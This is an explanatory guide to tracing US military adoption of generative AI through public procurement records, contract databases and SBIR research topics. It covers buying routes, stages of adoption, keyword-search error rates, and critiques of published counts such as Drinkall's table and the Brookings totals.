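# Using procurement records and research solicitations to track military adoption of generative AI

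## What military buying leaves on the public record

Armed forces buy generative AI, software that produces content such as text, images and code, much as they buy other software. US agencies must by law publish records of most of their unclassified purchases, and buying offices also publish the research calls and requests for bids that come earlier. Journalists and researchers use these records to find out which military offices have the technology and how far they have got with it. Most of the products are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise, translate and, given tools, carry out tasks.

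On 15 May 2025, for example, the US Army opened its Enterprise LLM Workspace, a website where soldiers and civilian staff can use models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others. The software comes from Ask Sage, a company founded in 2023 by Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), an article that the software drafted from prompts, the contract has a spending ceiling of $49 million and lets offices place orders for five years. Access was free for the first 30 days, and staff had already used the tool to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week.

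The contract records behind the article are more useful than the article itself. Federal Compass' *W9128Z25DA001*, a commercial copy of the official contract entry, dates the award to 24 January 2025, almost four months before the launch, and lists a single bid. Offices then placed orders, each with a date and a sum, and the Army raised the contract's ceiling at least twice. All of this is public, but a reader could not work out from it what soldiers type into the tool.

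Outsiders rely on procurement records because little else is public. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced that the agreements were for AI workflows "across a variety of mission areas". Much of the later use runs on classified networks, and the companies disclose little about it. The Intercept (2026) learned more by obtaining contract texts. Think tanks and academics also study procurement records, especially on Chinese military tender sites. So do firms that sell leads to government contractors, and their web copies of official records are often the easiest to find. The Pentagon seems to assume that rival militaries read the records too. Under *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities*,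 a defence procurement rule, it holds each contract report back for 90 days "in order to minimize risk to military operations".

### The chain of documents

A purchase can leave eight kinds of paper, in roughly this order.

| Document | Who writes it | Why it is public | Where to look | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Contracting office | To learn what firms can supply | SAM.gov | Any promise to buy |
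| Research topic | Technical staff of a service or agency | To draw proposals from small firms | The Pentagon's SBIR portal | What the office already uses |
| Solicitation (request for bids or proposals) | Contracting office | Competition rules | SAM.gov, or the buyer's own site | Who bid, and whether anyone won |
| Award record | Contracting officer | Spending-transparency law | SAM.gov, USAspending | The contract text, the users, the tasks |
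| Contract change | Contracting officer | The same law | The same sites | The reason for the change |
| Budget justification book | Each service or agency | To win money from Congress | The Pentagon comptroller's site | Classified lines, small purchases |
| Test request | Programme or test office | To hire testers or find tools | SAM.gov, the SBIR portal | The results |
| Issue to users | Public affairs office | To attract users | Service websites, trade press | What people do with the tool |

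Military purchases can skip steps or follow them in a different order. Budget books appear every year, often well before the awards they fund, and the Ask Sage contract came from direct negotiation with one firm.

The first formal record is often a "sources sought" notice, in which a contracting office asks the market what it can supply. In one notice, copied by the tender-tracking site FedOps, the office asked about commercial LLM "trainers" that could turn technical documentation into training material. The notice opened with a warning that it "does not constitute a commitment by the Government". Other needs appear only in press coverage. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) traces the Workspace to Project Athena, an Army study of the uses and misuses of generative AI in back-office work such as summarising contracting and policy documents.

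Research topics mostly come through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which pays small firms for a feasibility study in Phase I and a prototype in Phase II. Phase III covers further work or purchase, with money from outside the programme. New topics go up on the first Wednesday of each month, according to the official Defense SBIR/STTR site. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), which drew on interviews with the programme's managers, found that a technical specialist usually leads the drafting over two to four months, with ideas from military and civilian staff. Some agencies also invite large defence contractors to suggest topics, so a topic may reflect what suppliers want as well as what soldiers want.

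Some topics are specific. In one, which Sweetspot has copied as *Trusted, Generative AI for Acquisition Process Acceleration*, the Air Force asked for a tool to automate repetitive steps in its own contracting. Since 2018, though, the Air Force has moved largely to "open" topics, which name a broad technology area and let firms propose the problem. An open topic is therefore poor evidence of what the military wanted. A lack of topics doesn't prove much either. Almost all the intelligence agencies stay out of SBIR, and the programme's legal authority lapsed for six months until April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). That lapse alone could explain a shortage of topics that winter.

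A solicitation is firmer evidence of intent to buy, since the buyer is now asking for offers. The Navy's information warfare command, on its NAVWAR solicitations page, asked for a generative AI "performance support system", with responses due on 17 September 2026. Because of the 90-day hold on publishing contract records, a contract signed the next day could not have reached the public databases by early December, so an empty search then would not show that no contract had been signed.

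After signing, a contracting officer normally has three business days to report the buyer, the seller, the dates, the sums and a short description. The descriptions vary widely in usefulness. Starbridge, another lead-selling site, copied one Ask Sage order that took effect on 22 August 2025. It was for an annual subscription with 100 million tokens a month for "ACC/A3", which is Air Force shorthand for the operations staff of Air Combat Command. (Tokens are the fragments of text that suppliers count to measure a model's use.) Federal Compass lists one order for that day, at $49,500, which is probably the price of this subscription. In HigherGov's copy of a $180,000 order from March 2026, *W9128Z25DA001-W9128Z26FA004*, the description only repeats the text of the main contract.

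Changes to a contract matter because the press tends to keep repeating the first figure. OrangeSlices AI's *AskSage lands $49M Generative AI Development SBIR Phase III IDIQ* reported a spending ceiling of $49 million for the Ask Sage contract, with no money yet obligated, meaning legally committed. Federal Compass lists a ceiling of $151 million, with $17.9 million obligated. By June 2026, HigherGov's *W9128Z25DA001* listed a ceiling of $200 million, with $19.5 million obligated. Between the last two records, the ceiling rose by $49 million and obligations by $1.6 million. Commercial copies of contract records also need checking against the originals. For example, Federal Compass lists this five-year contract as lasting 61 years, presumably a slip for months.

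Budget justification books explain to Congress, line by line, what each service wants money for, but Congress may not approve the requests. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *External Resources* lists the comptroller's budget materials among the public sources. Small software purchases may have no line of their own. According to a notice that SAM Daily (2025) copied, the Army's Criminal Investigation Division paid for H2O.ai licences with general operations and maintenance money, which also covers many other things. It is also unclear from the notice whether the software was generative, since H2O.ai sells non-generative machine-learning tools as well.

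Test and evaluation is the work of checking that a system functions, is safe and suits its military use. It appears in public records mainly when an office needs outside help, and the results are seldom released.

The evidence for the last step, issue to users, is mostly what officials choose to announce. Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, told an industry audience in June 2025 that the Workspace had grown from about zero to about 19,000 users in under 45 days. Breaking Defense pointed out that the free trial may account for some of that growth. The CDAO then gave Ask Sage $10 million to extend the service to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Federal Compass lists twenty orders up to late August, and none from June is that size, so the money either went through another contract or was added to an earlier order.

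User numbers can also go stale quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a free service for its whole workforce. Koppelman and Spendley's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, citing DefenseScoop, reports that five of six military branches had made it their main platform by February 2026. (The publisher's investment affiliate was betting against the shares of BigBear.ai, which had agreed to buy Ask Sage.) The Army kept the Workspace available and the award record stayed open, but that record would look the same if most users had left.

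### Where the databases are now

On 24 February 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) shut down public search on its Federal Procurement Data System site, FPDS.gov, where older guides send readers. The authoritative source is now SAM.gov, which holds both bid notices and award records, according to GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026). Searching the awards requires a user account but no special role, according to *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*. USAspending.gov offers the contract data without a login. Anyone whose software still uses the old FPDS data feed should move to the new SAM.gov interface, because *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), a notice of 11 August, set the feed's end for later in the fiscal year, which closed on 30 September.

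Both sites cover unclassified contracts above the "micro-purchase" threshold, which was $10,000 in 2022 according to *About the Data* (2025), the guide to USAspending. Smaller contracts sometimes appear too, such as a $990 order for Ask Sage. Subcontract data is less reliable. Main contractors report subcontracts of $30,000 or more, but they have often filed the same ones repeatedly, until the reported total exceeded the value of the main contract. This makes military use of generative AI harder to track, because a model maker may well be a subcontractor to a cloud company or an integrator. The independent journalist Jack Poulson has also reported on false $1 subcontract entries in the procurement data. He also found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract for "AI platform training" at US Cyber Command, which was on the public record but had received almost no public discussion beyond a LinkedIn post.

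### Four buying routes

The buying route determines which records exist and whose name is on them. The simplest route is an ordinary contract, in which one office buys a specified product or service at a stated price. In September 2024 the Defense Health Agency used one to buy Ask Sage tokens, licences and case studies for $1.3 million, and Federal Compass' *HT001524P0019* shows the whole sum obligated. The same entry lists the purchase under IT hardware, so searches by product category could miss purchases like this.

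A framework contract sets the terms first and leaves quantities to later orders. The 2025 Ask Sage deal is a framework contract that offices outside the Army can also use, and several of its order numbers carry Air Force or Navy prefixes. The contract's main entry gives the ceiling, and only the orders show how much each office spent. The largest listed order, at $10.9 million, accounts for well over half of the $17.9 million that Federal Compass had recorded.

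Other transaction agreements (OTAs) lie outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, usually for a prototype. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), by the GAO, Congress's audit office, explains how they work. The Defense Department must meet one of four conditions: a "nontraditional" contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part; all the significant participants are small or nontraditional firms; industry shares the cost, with at least one third coming from outside the federal government, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*; or a senior official approves an exception. If the department chose the firm by competition and the prototype succeeds, it may give that firm the production work without another competition.

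Two procurement terms are misleading. "Nontraditional contractors" include Microsoft, which received $1.7 billion through other transaction agreements (OTAs) from fiscal 2021 to 2024. A "prototype" may be a novel military application of a commercial product, so the word alone does not show that a system is immature.

The public record is also most often incomplete for OTAs. About half the prototype money in those years went through consortia, groups of firms whose manager circulates requests for proposals to the members and appears in the database as the vendor. The database lists $15.5 billion in obligations to one such manager, Advanced Technology International, which passed most of the money on. GAO also found that the department does not systematically track which ordinary production contracts grew out of prototypes, so nobody can trace every prototype to see whether it reached the troops.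 The department has agreed to fix this. Spending through OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for programmes on the department's software acquisition track. AI companies have reason to welcome that change. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such firms and concluded that they want negotiated, flexible and quick agreements.

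The fourth route is buying through a cloud provider or reseller. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) is based on a document dated 30 September 2024, in which US Africa Command argued for buying Microsoft cloud services, including OpenAI's tools, under an existing $9 billion framework without considering other vendors. The exact price was redacted, but the text put it below $15 million. The document was marked as not for release outside government and its contractors. OpenAI told The Intercept that it had no partnership with the command, which can be true because Microsoft was the seller. For the same reason, a search for OpenAI among vendor names would have missed the purchase.

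Some of this buying is now shifting from resellers back to manufacturers. In January 2026 the Army raised a contract with a Salesforce subsidiary from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) described this as a sign that agencies want to deal with manufacturers directly. Some manufacturers' names are therefore likely to appear more often from one year's records to the next without any change in what soldiers use.

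### Six stages of adoption

The evidence can point to one of six stages of adoption. The first is stated interest, as in the notice about LLM trainers. The second is funded research. OrangeSlices AI's *Agentic AI leader Accrete AI awarded $15M US Air Force AFRL SBIR* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory signed a four-year, $15 million SBIR Phase II contract for language AI that handles several kinds of data. Research money can also go to a system already in use, without ensuring that the system lasts. Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract* describes an award to improve NIPRGPT, the Air Force's own chatbot, which the service retired at the end of 2025.

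The third stage is purchase, as with the Defense Health Agency's tokens. The fourth is access, which means that people can log in. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) mentions the arrival of GenAI.mil in those terms. The fifth is routine use, which means that some regular piece of work now runs on the tool. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) describes an example, the Army help desk for budget and supply software. The sixth is use in operations, which would be something like an intelligence cell summarising intercepted messages with a model during a campaign. Procurement records rarely document this stage.

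A document proves only the stage of adoption that its wording and legal effect support. A sources-sought notice commits nobody to buy anything. A framework contract with no money obligated is permission to buy, and the orders under it are purchases. The subscription for Air Combat Command's operations staff is also a purchase, but it doesn't show that they used the tool in operations. Africa Command's paper calls OpenAI's tools "essential" to the mission, but strong wording is expected because an office that wants to skip competition has to argue that only one vendor will do. The paper shows that a headquarters responsible for military operations wanted the tools and had approval to buy them.

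## Finding the records that concern generative AI

Contract records carry codes for the buyer, the industry and the type of product, but no code reliably identifies generative AI. Researchers instead search for keywords, then decide which results concern the technology. The errors from these two steps are large enough that two serious counts of one year's federal AI contracts differ almost fourfold.

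### From a question to a published list

The search should start with a question narrow enough to settle whether doubtful records belong. For example, orders and awards can be used to answer "Which Army offices have paid for access to an LLM since January 2024?" but not "How does the Army use LLMs?" The question also determines whether to count contracts, orders or changes. The Army's Ask Sage deal is one entry in a list of contracts, many in a list of orders, and more still in a list of every change. The period covered should end more than 90 days before the search, because of the hold on defence contract reports.

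SAM.gov is the fuller source for awards because USAspending displays only part of the federal procurement data, according to GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025). Agencies also vary in how well they check their entries, and one that GAO examined had no statistically valid way of sampling its records for errors. Researchers studying demand also need bid notices and research topics.

*A comprehensive dataset of United States federal procurement from 1979 to 2023* (Omari, Alansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a bulk file of older contracts. The file stops about when the military began buying generative AI, but it is still useful for testing search terms. Nobody was selling LLMs to the Pentagon in 2015, so any 2015 record that a draft search returns is a false hit.

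The researcher then chooses search terms. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched civilian agencies' grant announcements, called notices of funding opportunity, for 13 terms taken from White House definitions of AI. The list included "generative AI", "genAI" and "foundation model" but not "large language model", which they found often appears next to a broader term. Omitting it is reasonable when searching grant notices many pages long, but risky when searching contract entries with a single line of description, which may not include a broader term.

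A search for generative AI needs at least four kinds of term:

- names for the technology, such as "generative AI", "large language model", "LLM" and "chatbot"
- products and models, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Ask Sage
- companies, including the resellers and cloud providers through which the military buys models
- descriptions of the work, such as "course of action generation", military language for drafting options for a commander

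All of these search terms also match unrelated records. An LLM is also a master's degree in law, which some military lawyers take. Gemini was a space programme, Claude is a first name, and a "token" may be a security device. "AI" has to be searched as a whole word, because the letters also occur in "aircraft", "repair" and "maintenance", which are common words in defence contracts.

The researcher then downloads the full text of each record, with its attachments, and notes the date, since agencies amend notices. Bateyko and Levy collected theirs in three rounds, finishing in September 2023, April 2024 and January 2025.

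One purchase may appear as a notice, two amendments, an award, several orders and a series of changes, and then again on every commercial site that copies them. A researcher can group these records by contract and order number, but deleting the later versions as duplicates would be a mistake because AI work may be added in an amendment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the university's AI institute, found that agencies have increasingly added AI work to awards they made earlier. Counting the whole award as AI spending would therefore inflate the totals for earlier years, so Stanford HAI counted only the transactions that follow the first mention of AI in an award.

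The next step is classification, or deciding whether each record belongs on the list. Stanford HAI matched contract texts against a dictionary of AI terms, expanded using Word2Vec, a program that suggests words used in similar contexts. Two language-analysis models then scored the relevance of each match. Staff read every award that scored below 20% and every high-value award regardless of score. This is a sensible use of reading time, but it only removes false hits, because awards that matched no dictionary term never reached the models or the staff.

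An LLM can now read every record and should cope better with vague wording than a list of terms does, but its answers also need checking. For a separate count of AI laws, Stanford HAI's partner, the Digital Policy Alert, had Google's Gemini classify each text and then extract the exact passages that supported the classification. This would suit contract records too, because a person can check a quoted sentence in seconds.

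Checking search results by hand changes the count a good deal. Bateyko and Levy narrowed 80,246 entries in the grants database to 40,514 complete notices from civilian agencies. Their search terms matched 633 of these. After reading the matches, they discarded more than a third, leaving 407.

The last step is to publish the list with its record numbers, the search terms and date, and the rejected records with the reasons for rejecting them. Few researchers publish all of this. Stanford HAI explains how it built its dictionary, but its methods appendix omits the terms. Bateyko and Levy print their terms and offer the data on request.

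### What keywords miss and what they wrongly catch

Short descriptions cause most of the misses. Bateyko and Levy searched the grants website's summaries of 407 notices that they knew concerned AI, and only 68 summaries (17%) contained one of their search terms. They then searched USAspending for the grant programmes behind the 2024 notices. For about a third of the programmes, no spending record contained an AI term, though they caution that some grantees may not have used AI.

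An accurate record can also omit the technology. Public housing officials used federal crime-fighting grants to buy security cameras, and some used the cameras with facial recognition to track tenants. The spending records list neither the cameras nor the facial recognition.

Military records have the same problem and some others. A product name may not include the word "AI", and an order may list only an annual subscription and some tokens. Contract titles can be even vaguer. In *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, Deltek, a firm that sells market information to contractors, attributes the 2023 peak in federal AI spending largely to task orders under a few contracts, one of which was called "Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services". Orders under older contracts are also easy to miss because the parent contract may predate generative AI. Africa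 Command, for example, bought OpenAI's tools through an existing cloud framework.

False hits have several sources. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that vendors may load their applications with keywords when AI is a small part of the work. Buyers also mention AI without requiring it. Of the 407 notices that Bateyko and Levy kept, 109 merely suggested it as one tool that applicants might use. If a line in a military bid notice welcomes "innovative approaches, including AI," a researcher should not record it as demand for a generative system.

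Some search results mention generative AI because they restrict its use. A Library of Congress programme barred grant winners from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, and listed ChatGPT, Midjourney and other tools as examples. A search for product names would return it as a strong match. The most common false hit is probably a record about another kind of AI, such as software that recognises vehicles in drone footage.

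### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 notices, of which 1,000 concern generative AI. A classifier finds 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the 1% share is realistic, since Bateyko and Levy kept 407 of 40,514 notices.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records concern generative AI, and a classifier flags 90% of those (its recall) and 2% of the rest. It returns 900 correct hits and 1,980 false ones, so only 31% of its 2,880 hits are correct (its precision). Even a fairly good classifier has low precision here because relevant records are rare, and the 2% error rate applies to 99 times as many records as the 90% recall. Reporting all 2,880 hits as generative AI notices would give almost three times the true number.

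A researcher can make up for low precision by reading every hit. At two minutes a record, 2,880 hits take 96 hours and yield about 900 relevant records. Filtering the notices first also raises precision, but it misses some relevant records. Suppose the researcher keeps only notices filed under software, which leaves 10,000 notices, 800 of them relevant. The same classifier now flags 720 relevant and 184 irrelevant records, so about 80% of its hits are right. But it finds only 72% of all relevant records, down from 90%, because 200 of them were filed under something else, as the Defense Health Agency's Ask Sage tokens were.

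The 100 missed records are a harder problem. They are among the 97,120 notices that the classifier did not flag, about one in every 970. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged notices would contain one missed record on average and take 33 hours to read at the same speed.

A sample expected to contain only one missed record gives very little information about recall. There is a 36% chance that it contains none. By the usual 95% standard, that result is compatible with up to about 290 missed records, so recall could be anywhere from 76% to 100%, but a researcher might conclude that the search missed nothing. Finding three in the sample is also quite possible, and would suggest 291 missed records in total when the real number is 100. To expect even ten in the sample, the researcher would have to read about 9,700 notices.

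It is better to sample the unflagged notices where misses are likely. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged notices come from companies known to sell generative AI, and 60 of the 100 missed records are among them. A random 1,000 from that group should contain about 12, enough for a rough estimate of the 60. This leaves out the other 40, so the estimate is a minimum for the total number missed. Stanford HAI and Bateyko and Levy both explain how they checked their hits, but neither describes sampling the records that their terms did not match. Bateyko and Levy say that their count is too low.

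### Drinkall's table of military LLM projects

Drinkall (2025) applied the method to the US military on a small scale in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, compiling a table of defence projects that use LLMs to support decisions. Drinkall did this to show the practical relevance of the paper's main study, which recorded how often three commercial LLMs chose civilian targets in simulated conflicts.

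Drinkall first searched SAM.gov and USAspending for contracts active or awarded in 2024 and 2025, using terms such as "LLM", "Generative AI", "course of action generation", "AI agent" and "decision support". Drinkall then added reports from the defence press, announcements from the CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology), and statements from vendors such as Palantir, Scale AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Projects qualified if a source explicitly mentioned LLMs or generative AI for planning, targeting, intelligence or operational decisions, or if the functions described implied an LLM. The table marks LLM use as "inferred" in the latter cases. Approvals to host a model on classified systems also counted.

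The result has eight rows, six explicit and two inferred. Drinkall's version does not have the last column below, which classifies each row by the kind of event behind it.

| Row | Date | LLM use | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (Palantir) | May 2024 | Inferred | Contract |
| Army Vantage extension (Palantir) | December 2024 | Inferred | Contract extension |
| Defense Llama (Scale AI) | 4 November 2024 | Explicit | Product launch |
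| Claude on Impact Level 6 (Anthropic, with Amazon and Palantir) | November 2024 | Explicit | Hosting clearance |
| GPT-4o on Impact Level 6 (OpenAI, through Microsoft) | January 2025 | Explicit | Hosting clearance |
| Thunderforge (Scale AI, Anduril, Microsoft) | March 2025 | Explicit | Prototype award |
| CDAO agreement with OpenAI | 17 June 2025 | Explicit | Agreement |
| CDAO agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI | 14–15 July 2025 | Explicit | Three agreements |

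Drinkall labels the date column "Date Awarded", but three of the six explicit rows are not awards. One is Scale AI's launch of Defense Llama as a product, which does not show that any office had bought it. The other two are clearances, which are approvals. In the remaining rows, Thunderforge and the CDAO agreements, the government signed something and LLMs were plainly the subject.

The GPT-4o row also contains an error. Drinkall describes the model as cleared for Top Secret use in Impact Level 6 environments. Impact Levels are the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be, as defined by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) limits Level 6 to information classified SECRET or below. The intelligence agencies have their own approved services for anything higher. GPT-4o may also have had a Top Secret approval, but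 it would have been a separate one.

DISA gives a cloud service a provisional authorisation once it judges the service secure enough for military data. The official responsible for each military system must then issue a separate authorisation accepting the risk of using that service. A provisional authorisation therefore permits hosting but is weak evidence of use. For Level 6, a Defense Department office must sponsor the service, and the provider must already be under contract to a federal agency. A Level 6 authorisation therefore shows that somebody in the department wanted the service enough to sponsor it.

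The inferred rows are weaker. For Army Vantage, a data platform, Drinkall only predicts that the extension "likely enables future LLM workflows". The Maven row describes software that combines sensor data and detects threats, which older kinds of AI can also do. Yet a few pages later Drinkall names Project Maven alongside Thunderforge as a system that uses LLMs to suggest courses of action, without saying that this is inferred. The table also calls Thunderforge "piloted" in the Indo-Pacific and European commands, while the main text says that initial deployment there is planned.

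These problems don't affect the simulations, which needed only a reason to test commercial models, but they matter to anyone who uses the table as a list of LLMs in military use. Drinkall calls the overview conservative, and it may well omit projects, but several rows overstate the events behind them. The table also gives no sources for individual rows, so a reader can repeat the search but cannot trace a row back to a contract. The appendix does not say how many records the searches returned or how many Drinkall rejected. Adding a contract number or the words "company announcement" to each row would have solved most of these problems.

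### Counts of federal AI contracts

Other counts go to the opposite extreme and cover the whole government with very few search terms. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected new federal contracts whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, with $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department had 1,319 of the contracts and almost 99% of the potential value.

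The two terms miss any contract described only as "machine learning", "LLM" or a product name. They also include, at full value, any contract that mentions AI in passing. Counting the full value matters most for the $91.8 billion in potential value, because most of it is in contracts where the government sets prices order by order and may never place the orders. The amount obligated is less than a tenth as large.

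The growth rates also need caution. The three Brookings studies cover periods of more than five years, 20 months and 30 months, so comparing their totals does not give annual growth. The 2024 figures are also inconsistent. The 2026 study reports 489 contracts in that year's dataset but lists 657 for the Defense Department alone. The earlier Brookings study has the same 657, plus 115 for NASA and 49 for the health department. Most likely, the agency figures were running totals that included contracts from the first study. If so, the counts behind the rise from 657 to 1,319 defence contracts may not be comparable.

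Stanford HAI used a much longer dictionary and got much smaller totals. For 2013 to 2024, it counted 3,347 AI contracts worth $3.9 billion and 185 other transaction agreements worth about $0.7 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 73% of the combined money. Stanford HAI also counted 22,364 grants worth $15.9 billion, mostly from the health department and the National Science Foundation, so a study that leaves out grants will miss most federal AI funding outside defence. The count stops before the CDAO's 2025 agreements with the model makers. The total is also lower because it includes only money that follows the first mention of AI, which is probably closer to what agencies spent on AI than counting the full value of each contract.

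Estimates of federal AI spending for the same period vary widely with the method used. Bloomberg Government, using more than 100 keywords, put federal AI contracts at $1.8 billion for fiscal 2020, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* printed that figure. The chart in the 2026 edition implies about $0.5 billion for 2020. For 2022 to 2024, Deltek counted $5.6 billion in contract obligations, while Stanford HAI's chart implies about $1.9 billion. The three-month offset between fiscal and calendar years cannot explain gaps this large.

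The counts agree more closely on who is buying and selling. Deltek puts defence's share of the money at 72%, close to Stanford HAI's 73%. *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts* (2023), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, ranks the IT contractor ECS Federal first among sellers of AI to the US government since 2005. Stanford HAI also ranks ECS first, but CSET's total for the company is only a little over $78 million, from four contracts. Rankings and shares seem to vary less with method than dollar totals do.

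None of these counts separates generative AI from other AI, so they can't show how many LLMs the military has bought. At five minutes each, one person could read the descriptions of all 1,319 defence contracts in the Brookings data in about three weeks and mark the ones that concern generative AI. That person would then need to search by product, company and reseller to find contracts whose descriptions never mention AI.

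## Reading small-business research topics

An SBIR topic is often the fullest public account of what a military office wants generative AI to do. The specialist who drafts it writes for small firms that may never have worked for the military, so the text usually explains the problem as well as the product. A topic is early evidence, because it appears before any firm has bid and the office may end up funding nobody.

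### What each part of a topic is worth

The Navy's first SBIR round of 2025 had 73 Phase I topics, including "Asymmetric Large Language Model Aided Cyber Effects" (ALL ACES) from the Office of Naval Research. The Department of the Navy's *25.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Proposal Submission Instructions* give the topic's full text in a format that the other services also use.

The form opens with tags for the Pentagon's "critical technology areas", which are of little use for identifying generative AI topics. ALL ACES is tagged "Advanced Computing and Software", but so is the next topic in the document, a sensor to confirm that an aerial refuelling hose has latched onto its probe.

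The objective comes next and describes in a sentence or two what the office hopes to get. The ALL ACES objective is a platform for cyber and electromagnetic operations (hacking, jamming and the defences against them) that would support targeting and mission planning. An objective alone proves only stated interest, the lowest of the six stages of adoption.

The description is the most useful part because it has to explain why the office wants the product. The Navy cites "challenges in cost, processing-latency, and talent shortages" in its cyber operations. An office knows its own problems better than it knows what a new technology can do, so its account of the problem is better evidence than its proposed solution. The description also sets out what firms may offer. The Navy let them work on "one or more" of three areas (AI, advanced computing and cybersecurity), so a Phase I award under this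 topic would not prove that the winner was working mainly on language models.

The phases show how far the office expects to get. In Phase I, a firm would define the architecture and select an AI model, which implies that the Navy had not settled on one. The Navy pays up to $140,000 for six months, plus an optional $100,000 for six more months to cover the wait before Phase II. In Phase II, the firm would build a prototype with a "chat-style interface" for Navy and Marine Corps staff to evaluate. This phase aims for level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. Phase III aims for level 7, which means a prototype has worked in an operational setting.

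The Phase III field is the weakest evidence of the three. The Navy wrote that success in Phase II "is expected to result in Phase III funding", but SBIR money cannot pay for Phase III, so the funding has to come from another budget. Offices also list civilian markets in this field, and the lists can be far-fetched. The Army's topic on simulated battlefield data, for example, mentions drug development and the stock market.

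Few topics name a military customer, and those that do are valuable evidence of possible adoption. For *Small Business Research Programs* (2024), GAO analysts coded all 507 topics that the Pentagon released in fiscal 2023. They found that 56 of the 469 conventional topics (12%) and one of the 38 open topics identified a specific defence programme that might adopt the product. For ALL ACES, the Navy names no programme, only the sailors and Marines who would evaluate the prototype. For the refuelling sensor, it names its MQ-25 tanker drone as a likely platform.

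Clearance requirements are much stronger evidence of planned operational use than export-control notices, though the two can look alike. For ALL ACES, the Navy expects the work to become classified in Phase II, and the firm must be able to obtain secret-level clearances for its premises and staff. This suggests that the Navy wanted to use the results on real systems or real intelligence, and that there will be fewer public records after Phase I. The Navy put an export-control notice on a topic for a shipboard refrigerator but not on ALL ACES.

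### Topics sorted by intended use

The topics below date from 2024 to 2026. They were chosen because they concern AI, so they do not show how the Pentagon divides its research money.

| Intended use | Buyer | Date | What a firm would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Navy | First round of 2025 | Platform to help plan attacks and defences (ALL ACES) |
| Influence operations | Air Force | December 2024 | Software to model and forecast a population's opinions |
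| Situational awareness | Army | 2024 round | Better LLM for summarising several kinds of input |
| Aircrew support | Navy | April 2026 | Assistant for the crew of the E-2D radar aircraft |
| Defence of infrastructure | Defense Logistics Agency | 2026 | Planner for responses to combined cyber and physical attacks |
| Weapon security | Army | 2025 round | LLM to find weaknesses in aircraft and missile systems |
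| Simulation | Army | February 2025 | Generator of realistic battlefield data |
| Training | Marine Corps | April 2025 | Tool to write and convert courses |
| Security paperwork | Navy | First round of 2025 | AI agents to help with approvals to run software |
| Contracting | Air Force | Closed June 2024 | Tool to automate repetitive steps |
| Left to the firm | CDAO | October 2024 | Anything generative that fits the office's missions |

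The Air Force's influence topic, *LLM for Assessment of Cognitive Warfare Effectiveness in Competition*, is the most startling. HigherGov reproduces the full text, which describes software that would gather news and social media in several formats, build a psychological model of a local population and forecast how it would react to events or messages. By Phase III, the software should suggest language that might change people's feelings. But the Air Force offered no data or equipment, and it told firms that "Customers for the capability should be identified during this phase" (Phase I), so the sponsor had no confirmed user at publication. For Phase II, it asked for "the integration of an artificial general intelligence", which no small firm could be expected to supply on a research contract. The drafting looks loose, so readers should not assume that every clause is a considered requirement.

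Titles can also mislead in the other direction. In *Generative AI Enabled Tactical Network* (2025), the Army asks for generative AI that makes up data for testing a network. The data would be vehicle tracks that follow plausible roads at a plausible speed, sent over a simulated connection that drops out as it might in combat. The customer is unusually clear, since the data would be used to test Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's main effort to modernise its command software. A researcher who had only the title might list this topic as generative AI for battlefield communications.

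"STRIKE AI", a 2026 topic from the Defense Logistics Agency, also has a misleading title. In the Phase I demonstration described in HigherGov's copy, the planner has to coordinate cyber and physical defences to protect a site such as a municipal water utility from a simulated attack. Phase II would extend this to a system such as a regional power grid, for up to $1 million over 24 months.

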